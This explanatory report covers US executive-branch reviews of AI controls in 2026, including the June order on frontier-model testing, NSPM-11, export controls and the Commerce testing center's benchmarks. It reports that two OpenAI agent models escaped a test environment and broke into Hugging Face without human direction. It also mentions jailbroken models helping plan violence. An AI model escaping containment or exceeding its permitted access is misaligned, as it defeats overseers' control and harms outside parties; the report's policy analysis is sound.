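# How the US executive branch reviews AI controls after frontier-model incidents

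## What a review of AI controls is and who takes part

A review of AI controls is an inquiry by the US executive branch into whether the existing limits on advanced AI models are enough. President Donald Trump hinted at one on 29 July 2026. The week before, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had disclosed that two of its models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. "We're looking at controls," Trump told a reporter from the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, in the Oval Office. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls*, Trump also said that things were "freewheeling a little bit" and that "we have to be careful in both ways". He did not want restrictions that would let China, which he said has "virtually no controls", move ahead. Mitchell took this as a sign that new controls were under consideration,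 and Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue* (2026) interpreted it similarly. Trump did not say which agency was looking at controls or what legal power it might use.

"Controls" can mean a developer's own safeguards, which include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring what it does, limiting who may use it, and putting barriers around test environments. It can also mean government restrictions on developers, such as requiring a company to get a license before foreigners may use its model. Trump's comparison with China, and his reluctance to restrict people he knows in the industry, suggest that he meant government restrictions, but the control that failed at OpenAI was a developer's safeguard. A company can repair its own safeguards at any time, while the government needs a legal basis to restrict anyone.

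The OpenAI models were frontier models, among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and they were working as agents. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an AI agent gets a goal and works through many steps. The model chooses an action, such as typing a command or opening a web page. Software carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. Developers try out agents in a test environment, a closed computer system that holds the files and tools for the task and should have no open route to anyone else's machines. If an agent finds a flaw in the barrier, it can continue its task outside. The signatories of a letter to Trump dated 30 July, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, stressed that the model had broken out "without human direction", meaning that no person had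 ordered the break-in.

### The forms a review can take

No statute sets out what a review of AI controls must involve. The lightest form is a briefing, in which company staff or officials tell the president's advisers what happened. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) contains a typical sign of one. An unnamed White House official told the news agency on 23 July that Trump's top technology adviser was monitoring the situation. Such monitoring does not commit anyone to a decision and may leave no public record, in which case outsiders have only the official's word that it happened.

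An interagency process brings in more people. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes the usual process for preparing an executive order. An official writes a draft, and the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, circulates it to other agencies, which commonly comment over at least three rounds. Justice Department lawyers then check that the draft is legal, and the White House staff secretary makes sure that the relevant people around the president support it. The president can skip all of these steps without legal consequence, and some presidents have done so for important orders.

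An agency also doesn't always have to consult others before using its own powers. In June 2026, the Commerce Department put export controls on two models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. S&P Global (2026) reported that there was no interagency review and that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said the law didn't require one.

An executive order can set the tasks and deadlines for a review. Trump signed one, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, eight weeks before his remark in the Oval Office. It gave agencies 30 days for some tasks and 60 days for others, including the design of a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government. The 60 days ran out on 1 August, three days after Trump spoke. "Looking at controls" may therefore have referred to work already under way rather than a new inquiry prompted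 by the OpenAI breach, but his reported answer doesn't make clear which he meant.

A task force puts officials under one leader for a limited time. The Super Intelligence Force, which the White House announced in October 2026, has 120 days and answers to the director of national intelligence. An advisory report carries less weight than the other kinds of review. Officials did not have to follow the advice of the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel Congress created in a 2020 law. The committee produced more than 30 reports between 2022 and 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

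### What orders, memoranda and agreements bind

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. Richards explains that it can have the force of law only if the president already holds the necessary power, either from the Constitution or from a statute in which Congress delegated it. Most orders govern officials and agencies and affect private parties indirectly. When someone challenges an order, courts may apply a test that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a 1952 case over President Harry Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Under that test, the president's power is strongest when Congress has approved the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has legislated against it. Congress can refuse to fund an order, and a later president can generally revoke it by signing another.

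A presidential memorandum can have the same legal force as an executive order. Justice Department lawyers concluded in 2000 that a directive's legal effect depends on its substance, not its title. The two differ mostly in how they are publicized. Executive orders generally appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, while a memorandum appears there only if the president decides that it has general legal effect.

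Three days after the June order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on the use of AI by the military and the intelligence agencies. The memorandum is addressed to officials, but its provisions on vendors and contracts may also affect defense contractors, according to Mintz's *AI* (2026), a law firm's Washington newsletter. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) cites a provision that allows the government to end contracts with suppliers whose repeated conduct conflicts with administration policy. Such a clause has little effect on companies that don't sell to the government.

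An order or memorandum allows an agency to compel a private company only if a law authorizes the agency to do so. Agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them, and a company can ask a court to set aside an unlawful command. Congress has never given any agency general authority over AI development. The Congressional Research Service counted fewer than 30 AI laws from 2017 to May 2025. Nearly half were provisions in spending or defense bills, and none created broad regulatory powers.

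Trump's June order says that nothing in its section on frontier models may be read as permission for compulsory licensing. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that he could not lawfully have required licences without invoking an existing statute or getting a new one, and that courts would have stopped a scheme without that backing. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* similarly says that any comprehensive system for licensing AI hardware and the creation and release of models would probably need substantial new legislation.

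In the meantime, the executive branch is left with existing authorities, the powers in statutes that Congress has already passed, often with other technologies in mind. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that relying on these powers is the most effective approach in the near term, but concedes that some areas may need new law.

A voluntary agreement binds a company only as far as the company has consented, and often a court would not enforce it. In September 2026 Trump announced an accord with the leaders of AI companies that would include internal and external reviews of the technology. The companies would largely police themselves, as the headline of Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) suggests. The weakness of such arrangements is incomplete coverage. The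 Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that under the June order's voluntary scheme, a major developer could decline to take part, or the period for examining a model could be too short to find the risks. Earlier testing agreements between the Commerce Department and two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, left out other frontier companies and did not provide for telling the public the results.

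Critics dispute whether the June order's scheme is voluntary. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, calls it voluntary "in name only", because ten days after the order the Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Anthropic and the public lost access to both models. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) came to a similar view, writing that the administration might in practice have created an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. Both infer pressure from the sequence of events, since the order contains no penalty for a company that refuses. But a developer that has just watched a competitor pull its best models from the market has reason to comply even without a written penalty.

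### Who advises, who tests and who can enforce

Most of the White House offices that appear in news reports about AI can only advise or coordinate. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), under Michael Kratsios, coordinates federal policy on AI research. It also led work on the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), under Sean Cairncross, coordinates cybersecurity policy. Cairncross has a role in almost every part of the June order, and Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open source AI models* reports that he briefed reporters on the launch of the order's review process in July.

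The National Security Council is the president's forum for foreign and defense policy, and its staff work under the national security adviser to get departments to agree on a position. The chief of staff manages the flow of people and papers to the president. The June order requires the agencies that design the testing scheme to consult the chief of staff through Cairncross. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), whose members come largely from outside government, writes recommendations. None of them can fine a company or stop a release, so their influence depends on persuading the president or a department with the legal power to act.

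The director of national intelligence oversees the intelligence agencies and can tell the president what foreign rivals are doing with AI, but does not regulate American developers. However, Memorandum 11 gives the director a role in joint work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI.

Two bodies do most of the testing. The National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Defense Department that intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, has the larger role under the June order. Its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting Cairncross and others and considering classified tests of the models' hacking ability. The other body is the Commerce Department's AI testing center, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and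 Innovation (CAISI) and told it to run unclassified evaluations, covering biological and chemical weapons as well as cyberattacks, and to make voluntary agreements with companies. A bad result from either body has no automatic legal effect on a developer.

Two other participants have statutory powers that do not extend to the release of AI models. The Treasury's powers cover finance and sanctions. Trump's June order nevertheless put it in charge of a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, issues "binding operational directives", which bind civilian federal agencies but not AI developers.

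The Commerce Department has enforcement power through its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export control system. On 12 June 2026, the department used that system in a new way. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the instrument, an "is-informed letter", which is a notice to a specific company that it needs a license for a specific thing. Anthropic had to obtain a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June.

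The Defense Department, which Trump's orders call the Department of War, is both a large customer for AI and an enforcer. It can write conditions into its contracts, and two statutes let it exclude a supplier as a supply-chain risk. In 2026 it used both statutes to designate Anthropic such a risk. A federal judge in California struck down one designation in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Government and Anthropic*, 2026).

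The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, so in principle it could pursue a developer that broke a public promise about safety. So far, Trump has instead directed the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission to act against conflicting state rules on AI, in a late 2025 order summarized in Holland & Knight's *Trump's Second-Term Executive Orders*.

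The Justice Department handles criminal cases. In the June order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. But the main federal hacking statute generally requires that a person acted knowingly or intentionally, so it is hard to see how prosecutors would apply it to a developer whose agent broke out on its own.

### From the 2023 order to the hands-off policy of 2025

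The federal government briefly required frontier developers to report to it. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), that gave more than 50 agencies over 100 tasks. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law for steering industry in the national interest, to make developers of certain powerful models report to the Commerce Department. The Congressional Research Service notes that the reports had to include results from red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. At first the rule covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, reportedly more than any model then in use. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, and the rule ended. By May 2025 one model, Grok-3 from Elon Musk's company xAI,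 had passed the threshold.

Three days later Trump signed his own order, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It required a review of what agencies had done under Biden's order; Klare describes it more strongly, as an instruction to end all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced models. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the coming US plan would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime". The AI Action Plan, released in July, treated AI as a race, above all with China, and called for removing regulatory barriers. But it also recommended that the Commerce Department's testing center evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and that the government strengthen its capacity to respond to AI incidents. It did not require any developer to submit a model for testing or to report an incident.

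## Claude Mythos and the executive order of June 2026

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, no federal rule required developers to show new models to the government. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a month, White House officials were discussing whether the government should see such models first, and on 2 June Trump signed an order inviting developers to provide that early access. The officials were responding mainly to a model's capabilities, and OpenAI did not disclose the Hugging Face break-in until more than a month after the order.

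### What Mythos could do

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking skill to its ability to write and reason about code. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its makers didn't intend, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. Many of the flaws were "zero-days", which the software's developers didn't know about. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. Anthropic wrote that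 the model found nearly all of the flaws without human steering.

Some industry experts suspected a marketing ploy, but a British government test supported much of the company's account. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the test. Researchers first gave the model exercises in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The researchers then had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that they estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model.

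Claude Mythos failed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment. The simulated networks lacked active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the researchers could not say whether it would get into a well-defended system. By mid-May a newer version of Mythos had completed both simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

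Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. OpenAI also chose a tiered release for its hacking-capable model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. The most capable models now reached selected companies first and the public later, if at all, and the June order based its testing scheme on that sequence.

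### Who heard about it in April

About a week before Anthropic's announcement, Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google's parent company and two security firms about AI security on a call, according to a CNBC report cited in Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* attributes Vance's growing concern to a White House briefing on Mythos.

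On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned bank chiefs to the Treasury to make sure they were preparing for attacks that used such models. Unnamed people familiar with the meeting described it in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Bessent later became one of the main advocates of an order. Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* credits him with steering the administration away from its hands-off approach over the following months.

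Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) cites a company official as saying that Anthropic also briefed CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses the AI testing center. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) cites sources as saying that, despite the briefing, CISA still couldn't use the model two weeks after the announcement, although the agency leads the defense of civilian federal networks. The Commerce center was reportedly testing Mythos by then, and the NSA was using it even though its parent department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

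The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about Mythos on 17 April. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) cited an official who asked for anonymity for the plan to meet. The White House confirmed the meeting afterwards and called it "productive and constructive". When reporters asked Trump about it, he answered "I have no idea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026). He may have been unaware of the meeting or only of what was said there. Either way, his chief of staff was dealing with Mythos before he showed any public interest in it.

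Later in the month, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a classified briefing to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to a committee aide cited in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. OpenAI said it had also briefed other House and Senate committees and the White House that week. At a separate briefing, members of the Homeland Security Committee saw how "jailbroken" models, whose safeguards have been bypassed, could help plan a school shooting or a bombing. Some members asked for guardrails afterward, but the White House acted next.

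### From a working group to a canceled signing

In early May the New York Times reported that the administration was discussing an order to set up a working group of officials and technology executives. The group would examine ways to oversee new models, possibly including a formal government review before release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that some officials wanted the government to get first access without the power to block a release, and that White House staff had already briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans. All of this came from unnamed sources. A White House official called talk of possible orders "speculation".

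The government was already trying to influence who could use Mythos. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that around this time the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120, citing security. Officials also worried that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve government users as well, but the company denied this. The government had no licensing system under which it could refuse permission for the expansion.

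On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, made the discussions public when he said on Fox Business that the White House was studying an order under which future models would be released only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) described the idea as a vetting system for models like Mythos. The comparison suggested far more than early access, because a company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and the company bears the burden of proof.

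The White House soon backed away. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that Wiles tamped down Hassett's comments inside the administration. David Sacks, who had left his post as the White House's AI and crypto "czar" in March but still co-chaired PCAST, argued on the same network that the real problem was foreign. He said Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months, so the government should harden American systems rather than constrain American companies. In April he had said that Anthropic often scared people as a tactic but that its warning about Mythos was "more on the real side".

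The officials who wanted an order also disagreed among themselves. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported that Bessent thought a top White House cyber official was moving too slowly, and that the drafting exposed a turf clash. The article places Cairncross, the national cyber director, at the center of the clash.

By 20 May the White House had a text of the order and had invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign it the next afternoon. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

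Accounts of what changed Trump's mind rest mostly on unnamed sources. Axios' *Trump's AI executive order face-plant* (2026) reports that Sacks, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and xAI's Elon Musk each spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become mandatory and slow American companies down. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* cites Politico for a different explanation, that too many chief executives couldn't attend the photo opportunity. Trump's stated reason fits the first account better, since it repeats the argument about China. If that account is right, Sacks, who co-chairs a panel with no power to regulate, had more influence on the decision than any department did.

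Trump signed the order twelve days later. The signed text differed little from the leaked draft that Gizmodo published. The draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before its release to trusted partners, and the signed order cut this to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. The other notable change was to add the commerce secretary to the officials whom the scheme's designers must consult. The draft already contained the clause against mandatory licensing, so a missing disclaimer can't have caused the fear of licensing that reportedly stopped the first signing.

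No public document explains why Trump changed his mind. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, by Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, attributes the order to Mythos and the 30 days to a compromise between officials worried about security and those closer to the industry. The timing and Hassett's remarks support the link to Mythos. But Mythos wasn't the only pressure. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched its abilities within weeks, the public distrusted AI, and days before the canceled ceremony Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had asked the president for mandatory testing. Mythos probably prompted the order, while the industry and its friends in the administration did more to keep the terms mild.

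### What the order says

Most of Trump's order concerns the government's own computers. Within 30 days, by 2 July, the Defense Department and the committee responsible for national security systems had to prioritize protecting their networks. CISA had to issue directives for civilian agencies and help places such as rural hospitals and community banks get defensive tools, including advanced models where appropriate. The Treasury had to set up its clearinghouse for software flaws in the same period, which puzzled some in the industry because CISA and NIST usually do such work.

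Section 3 sets out the testing scheme, which the Treasury, the NSA and CISA had to design by 1 August in consultation with the president's science and technology adviser, the commerce secretary and Wiles. The scheme applies to "covered frontier models". The three agencies must create a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and use it to set the threshold for coverage, which the NSA director applies. The text in the Federal Register contains no number or list that developers could use to tell whether their models are covered. Biden's reporting rule had used a published threshold of computing power, which developers could check their own models against.

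The order covers models based only on their hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers. Agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The order does not name the Commerce Department's AI testing center, which already had testing agreements with companies. The center could take part through NIST, but the order gives it no decision to make. The agencies have not published the procedure they later wrote under the order.

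Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. It can then give the government access under rules that protect the developer's trade secrets, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will get the model early. Press accounts disagree about the period of government access. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) describes it as up to 30 days before a broader release, and Klare describes a review before public release. The period in the order itself runs up to the date when developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners".

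If the scheme had existed in the spring, Anthropic could have given the government access to Mythos for up to 30 days before releasing it to Apple, Microsoft and the other partners. A public release might have followed months later or never. The government therefore gets access before the security teams at those companies, as well as before ordinary customers. Just Security calls reports of a 30-day review before public release mistaken and notes that trusted partners may keep their privileged access indefinitely.

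The 30 days are also a maximum. A company does not have to wait out the full period or obtain approval at its end, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains. But the order sets no deadline for the government to decide whether a model is covered or to advise on who should be a trusted partner. A cautious developer that waits for both answers could be delayed by much more than a month.

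Section 3 ends with the clause against licensing, which applies only to "this section". Officials therefore can't use the testing scheme as their legal basis for refusing a release, but the order's final section expressly preserves every power they hold under other laws. So the export controls on Anthropic's models ten days later did not breach the clause. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* describes the clause more broadly, as a ban on an "FDA for AI", and Sacks similarly said that the order expressly forbids a licensing regime.

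### The June national security memorandum

The main aim of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, is to speed up the use of AI by the military and the intelligence agencies. In it, Trump told agencies to get the most advanced models from several vendors "without delay" and to rewrite their purchasing rules within 120 days. He also revoked Biden's October 2024 memorandum on the same subject.

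The memorandum also restricts vendors and agencies, but not the release of models to the public. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can switch off, degrade or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This provision bears on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over who sets the limits on military use. An agency head can exempt a supplier from the memorandum's contract-termination clause for up to a year, but must report the exemption to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

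The memorandum also gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the department's directive on autonomous weapons, and gave the NSA and the director of national intelligence 120 days to propose standard methods for testing AI in national security systems. It bars agencies from using AI to conduct unlawful surveillance or censor free speech. It also called for a classified annex within 90 days, so its public text is incomplete.

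Klare reads the memorandum, together with the order, as a turn towards caution. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues the opposite in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), saying that the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights while pushing agencies to adopt AI faster. Parts of the memorandum support each reading, but most of its deadlines promote adoption.

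The memorandum defines "AI incident response" as dealing with degraded performance or lost data in AI systems, including malfunctions and attacks on them. This matters in light of what happened in July because the definition does not obviously cover an agent that works very well and breaks into somebody else's network. The unclassified sections don't use the term again or assign anyone the task, so the memorandum did not publicly create a procedure for such a case.

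### Voluntary or mandatory review

Supporters of a voluntary scheme mostly argued that it wouldn't slow companies down. Trump's order attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation" with burdensome rules. Sacks also supported the scheme once the period had been cut to 30 days, saying that companies could now take part without delaying their releases. He expected it to cover only models that were much better at hacking than earlier ones, as Mythos was, and not every routine update. The order doesn't include that limit, so whether it holds depends on where the NSA sets the threshold. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, reports his remarks and describes 90 days as longer than a whole product cycle. If that is right, the companies had a serious objection to the earlier draft.

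Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argued that mandatory vetting would do little for security and would harm innovation and competition in an industry on which the American economy relied heavily. The article, published on 8 May, two days after Hassett's interview, opposed a formal approval process, which the signed order does not contain.

Frazier and Rozenshtein, two law professors, defended a voluntary review for a different reason. Officials were already getting access to models through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case, and a written process would at least be predictable. They conceded that a participating company might release its models later than a competitor that stayed out, and that officials could favor some firms when helping to choose trusted partners. They still supported the review, warning that without an established process,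 a major AI-driven cyberattack would force the White House to improvise, and that it would probably overreach.

Mehta and Williams found the order too timid. They expected it to change little in practice beyond bringing in more agencies, because Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's center test their models before release. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the largest developers were still on "the honor system". She wanted a law requiring them to publish safety plans, follow them and submit to outside audits. Bannon's group, on the political right, wanted compulsory tests. Both demands would require an act of Congress, at least as general rules for the whole industry.

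Görgen objected to the choice of the NSA as tester. He wrote that the FDA is a civilian body created by Congress and that companies can challenge its decisions in court. The NSA, he argued, works in secret and exists to protect the United States, so the public cannot learn from its evaluation whether a model is safe to use. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst who was glad that Trump had signed the order, shared part of this worry. He would have given the work to the Commerce center, with the NSA running a private test set to which anyone could submit a model.

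Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, thought the order went too far. He said it was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure" for licensing. He added that secrecy made it worse, because most researchers at AI companies lack security clearances and would not know whether the model they were training was covered. The LessWrong commentary goes further and, like the Center for American Progress, treats the scheme as voluntary in name only. The law firm Ropes & Gray was more measured in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), which calls the scheme voluntary in form but notes how much official apparatus it creates.

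The history of Mythos gives these critics some support. On the day of the signing, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says this followed several weeks of close collaboration with its partners, the security industry, the US government and others. The company does not say it waited for permission, but officials had opposed a smaller expansion a month earlier, and the larger one went ahead only after those discussions.

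Some critics call the order too weak and others call it coercive, and both can be right. It places no legal duty on developers, which Trahan and the CSIS analysts object to. It also places few limits on officials, who can delay a decision or use contracts to pressure a company, which is closer to Ball's concern. A statute could address both complaints by requiring tests and setting published criteria, deadlines for the government and a right of appeal.

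Making the scheme compulsory would not close a gap that the LessWrong commentary identified in June. The government's access is tied to a model's release to partners, but a developer may use and test the model internally well before then. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July escaped during such a test, and the order sets no requirements for how developers secure their test environments.

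## The Commerce Department's AI testing center

Officials reviewing AI controls need to know what the models can do, and they can either rely on developers' claims or have the government run its own tests. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a small center in the Commerce Department as the federal government's main AI testing unit. The center can offer reviewers technical advice from people who work neither for a developer nor for the president's political staff. That independence came into doubt in 2026, when White House officials told the center to stop publishing its evaluations, two directors left within about three months, and staff reportedly began answering to the White House.

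### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

At President Biden's direction, the Commerce Department created the center as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in March 2024 that the institute would work on reducing the risks of AI models and on watermarking AI-generated content so that people can recognize it. In August 2024 the institute announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

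The institute's standing fell after Trump returned to office. The administration left it out of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. That month, Fortune (2025) covered reports of coming job cuts at NIST, the institute's parent agency, though neither NIST nor the Commerce Department had confirmed them. Jason Green-Lowe, who led an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, said the cuts would take away the country's "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks from AI while saving very little money.

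In late May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported the planned name change, citing two sources, and described a draft press release that left the institute's duties largely unchanged. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced a name without the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that people had used "the guise of national security" to justify censorship and regulation.

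Lutnick's language suggested a bigger change than the new mandate made. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, judged the center's primary role to be "more or less the same". But Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* notes a new international task, arguing against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That task is in tension with neutral testing, because finding a serious danger in an American model gives foreign regulators a reason to restrict it.

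The center kept its agreements with developers after the change. On 5 May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, another government technology site. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the expansion a sharp change from the earlier policy of rapid innovation without guardrails.

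Under the new agreements, the center can test models before and after their public release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* adds that developers may hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards. A model that refuses to write attack code may still be able to write it, so testers who see only refusals can't tell how dangerous the model would be if somebody got around its safeguards.

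The center was renamed a second time after an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which Trump told the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page says the department is updating its communications to match, but gives no date for the center's change. News reports were using the new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), by 12 October, so the center probably adopted the name within two weeks of the order.

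The mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page closely resembles the 2025 version, with "SI" in place of "AI". It includes checking foreign systems for hidden backdoors and foreign influence. None of the listed tasks requires the center to publish its results or investigate an incident, so officials were able to stop the reports without changing the mandate.

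### How the center evaluates a model

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report, is the clearest example of the center's work. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. The center downloaded the model and ran it on servers it rented instead of sending questions to Z.ai. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

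The evaluators then gave GLM-5.2 and several American models the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In ExploitBench, a model gets a version of the software engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, along with a patch that shows where the flaw is. It must build the most powerful attack it can from that flaw, using up to 300 messages per task. The benchmark covers 41 flaws and awards credit in 16 steps, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes. CTF-Archive has 285 hard hacking puzzles. In PortBench, which the center built and keeps private, a model must rewrite a program in another programming language. In SWE-Bench Verified, it must fix real faults in public software projects.

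The scores below are percentages, and higher is better.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |

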